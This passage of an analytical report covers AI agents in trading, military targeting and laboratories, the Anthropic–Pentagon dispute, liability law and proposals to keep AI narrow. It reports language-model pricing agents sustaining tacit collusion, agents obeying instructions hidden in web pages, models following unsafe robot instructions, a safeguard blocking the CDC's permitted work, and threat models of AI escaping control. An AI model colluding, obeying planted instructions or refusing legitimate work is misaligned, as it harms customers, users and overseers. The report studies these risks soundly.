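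An independent second source can remove errors before an officer sees them. Suppose a separate kind of evidence wrongly confirms only 2 of the 10 bad nominations. Officers who catch 30 per cent of bad nominations would then approve an average of 1.4 instead of 7. A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would for five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. But a non-AI source can also be wrong. The database that listed the Minab school as a naval base might have satisfied such a rule, so the bill would do more good if it also required the second source to be recent.

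Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the software's score, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This takes longer, but it prevents them from simply agreeing with the software and produces a record of how often they differ from it.

Planting errors among the decisions a person reviews can test whether that person catches them. Airport scanners sometimes project a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, partly to keep security staff alert, since people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

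Planted errors also measure *c*, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. If a unit mixes 50 known mistakes into its nominations and the officers reject 40, the catch rate is about 80 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes, such as a school listed under its former use, or the test will measure the wrong skill. The unit also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted target the moment an officer approves it, because a failure would send a missile to a place the unit knew was wrong.

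## What changes when a general model works inside a narrow role

A program's decisions are easier to check if it can do only one thing. By 2026, however, many systems with a single job contained a general model, such as a large language model, that can do many unrelated tasks. A bank may use the model only to trade, and a laboratory only to plan experiments, but the same model could also write a poem or look for flaws in the bank's software.

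### The same actions, for many more reasons

Suppose two programs are each allowed to buy or sell up to 1,000 shares of one company an hour. The first follows a written rule based on price and volume. The second is a language model that also reads the news. Both have the same power over the market, but the language model might stop selling because of a rumour, guess from a rival's announcement that a large buyer is coming, or obey an instruction someone has hidden in a web page.

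The table shows what this does to the four scores in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profile.

| Property | What mainly determines it | Effect of adding a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which steps need a person's approval | None, if the approvals stay the same |
| Efficacy | What the system's tools can reach | None, if the tools stay the same |
| Goal complexity | How well the system plans and interprets goals | Often rises, because it can accept a vague goal such as "sell without alarming anyone" |
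| Generality | The range of tasks it performs well | Rises for the model, though the role may stay at G.1 |

A single generality score hides this gap, so scoring the model and the role separately would help. What keeps the role narrow also matters. A model whose only tool sends orders for one company's shares can't do anything else, whatever it reads. A model told to use its web browser only for trading can do anything else the browser allows if it stops following that instruction.

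### How much agents act

The tools that developers publish give some idea of what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools released between November 2024 and February 2026, all of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Some tools only read data or help analyse it, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money.

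Action tools grew from 27 to 65 per cent of use over those 16 months. The increase came mainly from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which restrict an agent's role the least. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast, including one that places trades through the MetaTrader platform.

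Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often an agent calls a tool or for what purpose. The data cover only public tools, so they provide little information about banks' private systems and none about military ones. They are good evidence that developers increasingly want agents to act, but weaker evidence of how much agents do in any particular field outside software.

### Language models that set prices

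Experiments with pricing agents show how a general model can behave when it can only set a price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, built competing sellers from DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. Each seller saw its own past prices, sales and profits, but not the formula linking price to demand. The researchers made some sellers "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period.

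| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two patient models, one much smaller | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
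| Five patient language models | 3% |

Two similar models kept prices high without an agreement, but a language model and a Q-learner (the simple table-based agent used in earlier collusion research) did not sustain collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner can't interpret a high price as an offer to cooperate. They conclude that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. Using models of different sizes would not be enough, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

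The Q-learner result needs some caution because the experiments lasted only 1,000 periods, while the Q-learners in the best-known pricing study took about a million to settle. It therefore rules out quick collusion but not slower collusion. Customers still paid 8 per cent more than the competitive price while the Q-learner was learning, a slightly higher markup than when two language models had unequal data.

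### Is anyone punishing the cheats?

High prices alone don't show that the agents are enforcing a cartel. To test for enforcement, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of rival.

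| Rival during training | What the model learned | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup, close to the competitive price | None |
| One that copies the model's last price | To keep its price high | None |
| One that cheats by undercutting | To match cuts | Matched the cut, and made cheating unprofitable in 4 of 9 training runs |

When paired with copies of themselves, models of the second and third kinds could earn the same profits, close to those of a full cartel. But a newcomer could profitably undercut the second kind, though often not the third. No model learned to start the price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, because the models rarely tried one during training.

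In a simulated share market, the same small model learned to order an amount equal to the asset value given in its prompt. Under Tran and Yu's formulas, a cartel member in that market would order about 1.06 times the value and a competitive trader about 1.41 times. The agents therefore made cartel-sized profits by accident, and neither reacted when the other cheated. With half as much random trading, the same rule would have been more aggressive than full competition. GPT-5.5, a much larger model with no special training for the task, traded close to the competitive level in both thin and deep markets.

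This weakens the case for calling the 22 per cent price rise collusion, since Keppo and colleagues measured prices without forcing any seller to undercut the others. Their sellers did write about avoiding price wars, but most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's tests never waged one. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices hurt customers whatever the agents are thinking. That is true, but the remedy depends on why prices are high. Breaking up an enforced cartel requires removing the threat of punishment, while changing a habit learned in training requires different training.

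### Claude inside Maven

The US military has used Claude, Anthropic's general language model, since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One was Palantir's Maven Smart System, whose own recognition models can do little besides detect objects in images.

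Reports agree that Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran but differ on what it did there. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, links the technology to the pace of the first day's strikes. The Decoder, also citing the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

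Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude in Maven. It notes that Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate Maven's other modules, much like a sophisticated interface.

The two accounts may be compatible, because the Post's list of tasks could describe Maven as a whole. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that, as of early March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude. The California court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses its model. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Claude helped officers work with intelligence and plan strikes, but it doesn't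 establish that Claude chose any target.

A model used only as an interface can still affect who is attacked. If an officer asks it to summarize the evidence on a building and the summary leaves out a recent report of children there, the officer may approve a strike they would have rejected after reading the full file. This risk would not show up in a list of the model's permitted actions, since the model only wrote a summary.

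### Eve designs an experiment

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a yeast study that added a language model to Eve, a robot scientist originally built to search for drugs. Older, logic-based software searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns, and a statistical model linked these patterns to measurements of amino acids in yeast cells. This process, rather than the language model, produced the study's 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better.

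GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then designed the experiments. One agent drafted several plans, a second picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for the machines. Software checked these instructions against the original hypothesis and had them rewritten up to three times if they failed. People reviewed every plan for safety, prepared the stock solutions and occasionally carried plates between machines.

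The team assessed nine hypotheses, one of them using existing data. The effect on the yeast's resistance was in the predicted direction in three cases, in the opposite direction in three, and unclear in three. Only the arginine hypothesis also passed the other two tests, which were whether the amino acid built up inside the cells as expected and whether a comparison substance had a different effect.

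The software correctly predicted three of the six clear effects, which is what coin tosses would give on average, though six is too few to judge how well it predicts. The experiments still produced new findings, including that the substance aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. That idea came from analysing an earlier experiment whose prediction had failed.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some steps but would have taken longer to develop. The model struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused an increase with a decrease. Ross King, the study's senior author, says in Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and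 overseeing ethics.

### A laboratory that adds to its own abilities

A self-driving laboratory can normally run only the procedures its engineers prepared. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, control of a Toronto laboratory's equipment and let them develop the missing procedures. The researchers supplied a scientific goal, photographs and details of the machines. The agents built a simulated copy of the laboratory, planned the robot's movements in it, and refined the delicate movements on the real robot using cameras and force sensors.

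The main experiment was a test of the laboratory rather than a search for a new material. The agents had to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. They wrote a protocol of 236 commands, ran it in a simulator, and locked the file so that the equipment would reject any altered version. A person approved the overall plan, and people mixed the starting solutions. The machines filled a 96-well plate with 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, sealed it, and loaded it into an instrument that heated and measured it for eight hours. The least acidic mixtures glowed most strongly.

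In another test, the agents found that a stirring device had nothing to hold a vial in place. They designed a holder, printed it in plastic and had a robot arm install it. The system had given itself a new action, which goes further than finding more uses for a fixed set, so a list of permitted actions drawn up at the start would soon have been out of date.

People had to step in more often than one might guess from the finished experiment. Agents acted on assumptions they should have checked, moved so cautiously that work stalled, or argued with one another until somebody intervened. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the agents couldn't detect the failure. The laboratory's most ambitious demonstrations, including a robot that carries samples between floors, took place only in simulation. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the approach saves engineers' time.

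### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

An image detector's design limits what customers can do with it, but a general model can do so much that the company selling it needs other ways to limit its use. Anthropic relied partly on a contract, and this led to a legal fight with the Pentagon in 2026.

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

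In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

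Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

**The Pentagon's case.** Hegseth objected to giving any supplier a veto. A Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that work "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a policy group that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

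If the Pentagon wants neither use, the two restrictions would barely limit it. But the two sides may mean different things by autonomy. American policy permits weapons that choose their own targets after a person activates them, and the Pentagon could say that such a weapon involves a human. "All lawful uses" would therefore probably include some weapons that Anthropic meant to exclude. The Pentagon has the stronger argument about control, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms. A developer may be better placed than a customer to judge reliability, so Anthropic has the stronger argument there.

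The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk.

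On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

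Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason not to let it kill without human control. At a hearing in May, appeals judge Gregory Katsas cited the same unpredictability as a reason for the government to be wary, saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is the main risk, replacing Claude with another company's general model would not remove it.

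### Does broad knowledge make a system safer?

A general model may detect a problem that a simpler program cannot represent. For example, a language model could have read the 97 error emails that Knight Capital's staff overlooked in 2012 and flagged that a function abandoned years earlier was producing them. It might also have flagged Citigroup's $444 billion basket of shares, although a simple size limit would have been more reliable.

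Noticing a problem is useful only if the model then refuses to continue or alerts someone who can stop the system. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that a laboratory's protections must not depend on the model refusing. The protections they use include speed limits, sensors that stop the robot on unexpected contact, and a separate control that lets a person halt everything.

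A model can also refuse when it should not. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. A safeguard meant for the general public blocked some of the agency's specialist work, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A program that could only analyse disease data would not have needed that safeguard.

A general model's breadth also makes it harder to test. If a trading rule depends on ten levels of price, ten of volume and ten of time remaining, a tester can try all 1,000 combinations. If the program also reads a 20-word headline, a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ headlines. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be too many sensible ones to test. Narrow neural networks can also have too many inputs to test exhaustively, but engineers can often describe the range of conditions the networks will meet.

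Changes that should make no difference can also affect a model's behavior. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price in their market by ten, which is like switching to a smaller currency unit, one untrained language model went from charging well above the monopoly price to almost exactly that price. Exam results are a poor substitute for testing a model in its role. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models that did well on questions about a scientific field were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

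On this evidence, a general model is more useful for preparing and checking work than for carrying out dangerous steps. The Toronto laboratory partly follows this approach. Once its agents have found a procedure that works, they save it as a fixed script, which runs without the language model. Engineers can test a script repeatedly before they rely on it. But the model takes over again when conditions fall outside what the script covers, and those situations are the hardest to test in advance. For a hazardous step, it would be safer for the system to stop and call a person.

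## Which laws apply and who is responsible

The AI laws of the past few years barely cover software that trades, nominates military targets or runs experiments. They concentrate on general-purpose models and on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan. Older laws on securities, war and workplace safety mostly govern this software, and some of them require proof that a person intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

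### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the official reason, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. A European army could therefore buy a target-nomination system like Lavender without meeting any of the Act's requirements. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a language model to both banks and armies still has to follow the Act in its civilian business.

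The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A laboratory like the A-Lab would probably qualify if it were in Europe, but a company using the same software to run a production line would not. Another exclusion covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into use. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which would presumably include a trading agent's trial with live orders.

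The EU AI Act does not exclude trading. But it applies to a program only if the program "infers" from its input how to generate its output, and the fixed-percentage algorithm in the 2010 flash crash arguably did not. A learning agent would fall under the Act, but most of the Act's demanding duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems.

The only financial uses listed as high-risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* are judging a person's creditworthiness and setting the price of life or health insurance, so trading is not included. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance even excludes software that decides whether to lend a client money for trading, on the grounds that such loans are not essential. The list mostly protects individuals from losing access to something they need, whereas a faulty trading agent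 usually does a small amount of harm to each of many investors. A controller in a future fusion power station might be high-risk, since the list includes safety components in electricity supply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, did not change this list but postponed the duties attached to it. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, even a credit-scoring system does not yet have to meet them.

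The amendment also moved machinery, including the commercial robot arms that many laboratories buy, out of most of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that lawmakers feared overlaps between the Act and the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced its original version with one close to California's law. Both laws cover developers of "frontier models".

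California's SB 53 covers a model only if it meets two conditions. Its training must have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take a computer performing a billion billion operations a second more than three years. It must also be a foundation model, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines as one with broad training data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A narrow agent does not meet this definition, however much computing power its maker uses. Most of the law's duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

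On a plain reading, a bank that adapts somebody else's frontier model for trading would not become a frontier developer, because the bank itself would not have used that much computing power. The original developer would still have duties, but they concern catastrophic risks, which both laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

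Neither law counts a fall in share prices as property damage. A repeat of the flash crash, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of market value, would not qualify on that ground even if a frontier model caused it. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and so probably most military uses of a model such as Claude.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's text allows 72 hours and raises the maximum to $3 million after a first violation. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

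Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress may override all three state laws. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

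### What sector law requires

Sector law regulates an activity regardless of the technology used. The table lists the main duties in simplified form and names the jurisdiction where it matters.

| | Trading firm | Military commander | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The firm, and in some cases its managers | The state, and individual commanders and soldiers | The employer, and the maker of a defective machine |
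| Tests beforehand | Every trading strategy, and again after a material change (EU) | A legal review of new weapons | Hazards to staff, and the safety of machines before sale |
| Reports | Suspicious orders and trades (EU) | Suspected war crimes, to superiors | Work-related deaths within 8 hours, and certain serious injuries within 24 (US) |
| Penalty | Fines, and prison for deliberate manipulation | Prison for war crimes, discipline for lesser failings | Fines, and up to six months in prison if a wilful violation kills a worker (US, first offence) |

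Trading firms have the most detailed preventive duties. The American market access rule and the EU's RTS 6 require automatic checks on orders, and EU firms must also follow testing rules. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that these rules never defined a distinct "strategy". ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has now described one in non-binding guidance as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective on its own. The duty to test again after a material change still suits fixed programs better than learning ones, because an agent that adjusts itself after every trade may change a great deal in a month without any single change being material.

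States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A government could argue that target-nomination software is not a weapon, means or method of warfare because it only gives advice, and skip the review. Reports of suspected crimes go to superior officers, who may have chosen the software or set its threshold.

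In laboratories, the law protects workers and neighbours but does not require anyone to check whether a discovery is real. When the A-Lab's team overstated how many new materials it had made, other chemists challenged the claim and a correction was published. American rules on research misconduct cover fabricated or falsified results but exclude honest error, so a scientist who trusts a program's mistaken interpretation of data has usually not broken the law.

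### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that changes its behaviour through experience may do something that neither of them intended or could foresee. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

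Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The officer who sent it did not choose the victims. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

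Knight Capital's failure in 2012 left no gap in responsibility, because its program did not learn and ordinary testing would have exposed the fault. The argument that learning systems create such a gap applies only if a system's learning makes a harmful act unforeseeable, and it is not enough that nobody foresaw the act.

One reply is strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. Many countries already apply it to keepers of dangerous animals. Strict liability compensates victims and gives owners a reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products moves in this direction by treating software as a product, so victims don't have to prove that its maker was negligent. The directive covers deaths, injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses. Makers also generally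 escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is close to the case that worried Matthias.

Another reply is to apply command responsibility, a doctrine from the law of war. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a program can't commit one.

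A third approach makes people answerable for the decision to deploy. An officer or manager may be unable to predict what a system will do next but can know that it is unpredictable. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle into fog is responsible for firing, even without knowing whom the shot will hit. The officer or manager should therefore be able to explain why they used the system, what tests they relied on and what limits they set.

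Suppose two firms separately train agents to maximise profit. As in the earlier invented market, each agent learns to buy 150 shares instead of 200, so the price stops at $103 instead of $104. A pension fund that sells them the 300 shares receives $300 less than it would have at the competitive price. Under strict liability, the firms would have to repay the $300 whether or not they were at fault. But somebody would first have to prove that $104 was the competitive price, which would be very hard in a real market.

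Financial firms' duty to supervise their staff and systems is roughly equivalent to command responsibility. A head of trading who saw unusually steady profits and asked no questions might have breached it. Answerability for deployment goes further because it also covers what happened before the first trade. The firm would have to show whether it had tested its agent against agents from other training runs, and what it would have done if those agents had kept profits high. Answerability for deployment is the best reply in this case, though it would not by itself repay the pension fund.

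Suppose an army kills a civil servant because Lavender gave him a high rating. If the disputed account that Israeli officers gave +972 Magazine is right, the army already knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Its commanders could therefore foresee thousands of mistakes, even though no one could have known in advance that Lavender was wrong about this man. That makes them answerable for the threshold they chose and for how briefly their staff checked each name.

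To secure a criminal conviction, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would generally have to prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or knew that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. An officer who honestly believed that the man was a militant would probably not be convicted. The same would be true if a human informant had misidentified the man, though the software may produce more such mistakes. Strict liability would help the man's family, but it would not make the officer criminally liable, and states rarely accept legal liability for deaths in combat.

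Matthias and Sparrow are therefore right about a smaller set of cases than their arguments suggest. If a well-tested system fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, nobody deserves blame, and the best remaining response is to compensate the victims. But in most of the known failures, someone missed a warning, set a limit too loosely or skipped a check.

### Intent when a program learns to collude

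American securities law is hard to apply to a program that learns to manipulate markets by itself. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main anti-fraud provision, requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, although many courts accept recklessness. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies the intent requirement as a central problem for regulators when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern without human direction. A trader who orders a program to mislead the market clearly has the intent, and one who notices the program doing so and lets it continue very probably does too. Intent is much harder to find in a firm that told the program only to make a profit and didn't know how it was doing so.

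The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises an argument by the law professor Tom Lin that lawmakers designed these rules for people with "discernable bad intentions". This is less true in Europe, where the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effect, such as a misleading signal about supply or price, so a regulator can fine a firm without proving intent. But even this definition is hard to apply to learned restraint, because an agent that buys 150 shares instead of 200 has sent no obviously false signal.

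Competition law has a related problem with AI agents that collude without an agreement. American law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", but neither generally forbids rivals from watching one another and independently keeping prices high. Goldstein explains that regulators have looked for explicit communication or intent because most experts thought people would struggle to sustain collusion without them. The simulated trading agents sustained it without either, which removes the reason for treating communication as the best sign of collusion, but a court would still have to find an agreement or concerted practice.

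Cases are easier when rivals agree to use the same pricing program, because the agreement is unlawful under ordinary competition law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes a little further. It covers pricing algorithms that use competitors' data and are shared by two or more firms. Two firms that train separate agents on their own would probably fall outside the law.

Lawmakers could instead ban the outcome and penalise any firm whose agent keeps profits above the competitive level. This would avoid the question of intent, but it would be unfair to firms whose agents had merely become too cautious, as in the noisy simulated markets. The ban would in effect require those firms to take larger risks.

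The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, says in *AI in capital markets* that supervisors should define clear accountability standards before firms use AI trading agents at scale. Such a standard could require firms to test for collusion, for example by forcing one agent to break from the agents' usual trading pattern and checking whether its rival retaliates. A firm that skipped the test or ignored its result would find it harder to argue that collusion was unforeseeable, a defence that published research on learned collusion already weakens. The test would still miss agents that keep profits high without retaliating, so regulators would also need to compare profits and prices across firms.

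### Sector rules or common rules

The argument for sector law is that an act does the same harm whether software learned the behaviour or a person programmed it. The market access rule applied to Knight Capital even though the faulty code was almost a decade old and nobody would have called it AI. A law that covered only learning systems would not have applied. Specialist regulators also know what makes an order, weapon or machine safe, and a second set of rules can add cost without adding protection. The EU gave a similar reason for moving machinery out of most of the AI Act.

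Common rules are better when the same general model is used in a bank, an army and a laboratory. Each sector's regulator may see only the failures in its own field, and may have no power to inspect the model. Lin adds that regulators have far fewer resources than the firms they oversee, which is a good argument for a shared technical body to examine models for all the regulators. Common rules could also even out the present differences in testing. An EU firm must test a small trading strategy, while an army may be able to use new target-nomination software without a legal review.

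That last benefit depends on covering the military, which the AI Act does not do. Governments are unlikely to let a civilian regulator approve targeting software, partly because the regulator would have to see classified information. A narrower set of common duties would be more realistic. These could require every sector to record what a system proposed, which version was running and what a person did with the proposal, while each sector's own laws continued to set the limits and penalties. Armed forces could keep these records secret but available to investigators.

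## Whether keeping AI narrow keeps it safe

Laws on trading, war and laboratory work mostly govern how people use existing AI systems. Some researchers start by asking what kinds of system anyone should build. They propose developing powerful AI for particular jobs and holding back from systems that are both general and autonomous. If they are right, people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without making something they can't control.

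### Three versions of the proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores several routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

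Karnofsky's argument needs two premises. The first is that programmers can separate the calculation from the act, as they could in practically all software at the time. The second is that a program that only reports its calculation has no incentive to mislead the reader, which holds if nothing in its instructions depends on what the reader does next. Neither premise requires the program to be narrow. Karnofsky wanted to limit AI's actions rather than its knowledge, and he wanted even a system much more intelligent than people to run as a tool.

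*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems translate, design, drive and do research. Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build a single general agent that improves itself. He argues that people value AI for the tasks it performs, and that no single task requires every ability. AI research is also a set of tasks, so specialised systems can speed it up without any of them rewriting itself. Engineers prefer separate parts that they can test and reuse. Finally, he argues that optimising a component for a limited task removes effort spent on anything else, including thinking about world domination. He accepts that some services may be agents, as long as their tasks are bounded.

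In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at mental tasks. He starts from the premise that AI systems learn to reach goals in ways their makers can't reliably predict or explain. He adds that people are so effective because they combine all three properties, so a system that did so at a superhuman level could replace them and escape their control. He also argues that governments could enforce a cap on computing power, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. He wants strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, and protection from it for those who build more limited systems.

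| | What it avoids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Software that carries out the action it has chosen | Intelligence of any breadth that only reports |
| Drexler | One general agent that improves itself | Any number of services, including agents with bounded tasks |
| Aguirre | All three properties at a high level in one system | Systems with one of the properties or, with great care, two |

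*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts Aguirre's framework of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its examples include a robotic lawn mower, which is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

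### Why narrowness should help

A narrow agent has a short list of possible actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) defines a domain-specific agent as one with a fixed scope of tasks and access only to the tools those tasks need. An engineer can set a limit on each action, which is much harder if the agent can open a browser or run any command. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that risk rises as users hand over more control. The highest level on its scale is a system that writes and runs its own code, and so has no fixed list of actions.

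Narrow AI is also easier to test. Relins and Birks (2026) make this case for police software in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. To build a program that matches faces, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure how often the program is wrong. They can then compare its error rates for different ethnic groups. When a general model summarises a witness statement, there is no single correct summary to check it against, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Building a narrow tool also takes time and money, which gives auditors a chance to keep up, whereas a new use for a general model requires only a prompt.

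Relins and Birks admit that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. They argue that its faults can be found, but finding them requires somebody to know the right answers. Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza, had a narrow task, but its training data contained no confirmed civilians, so narrowness alone could not make its mistakes measurable.

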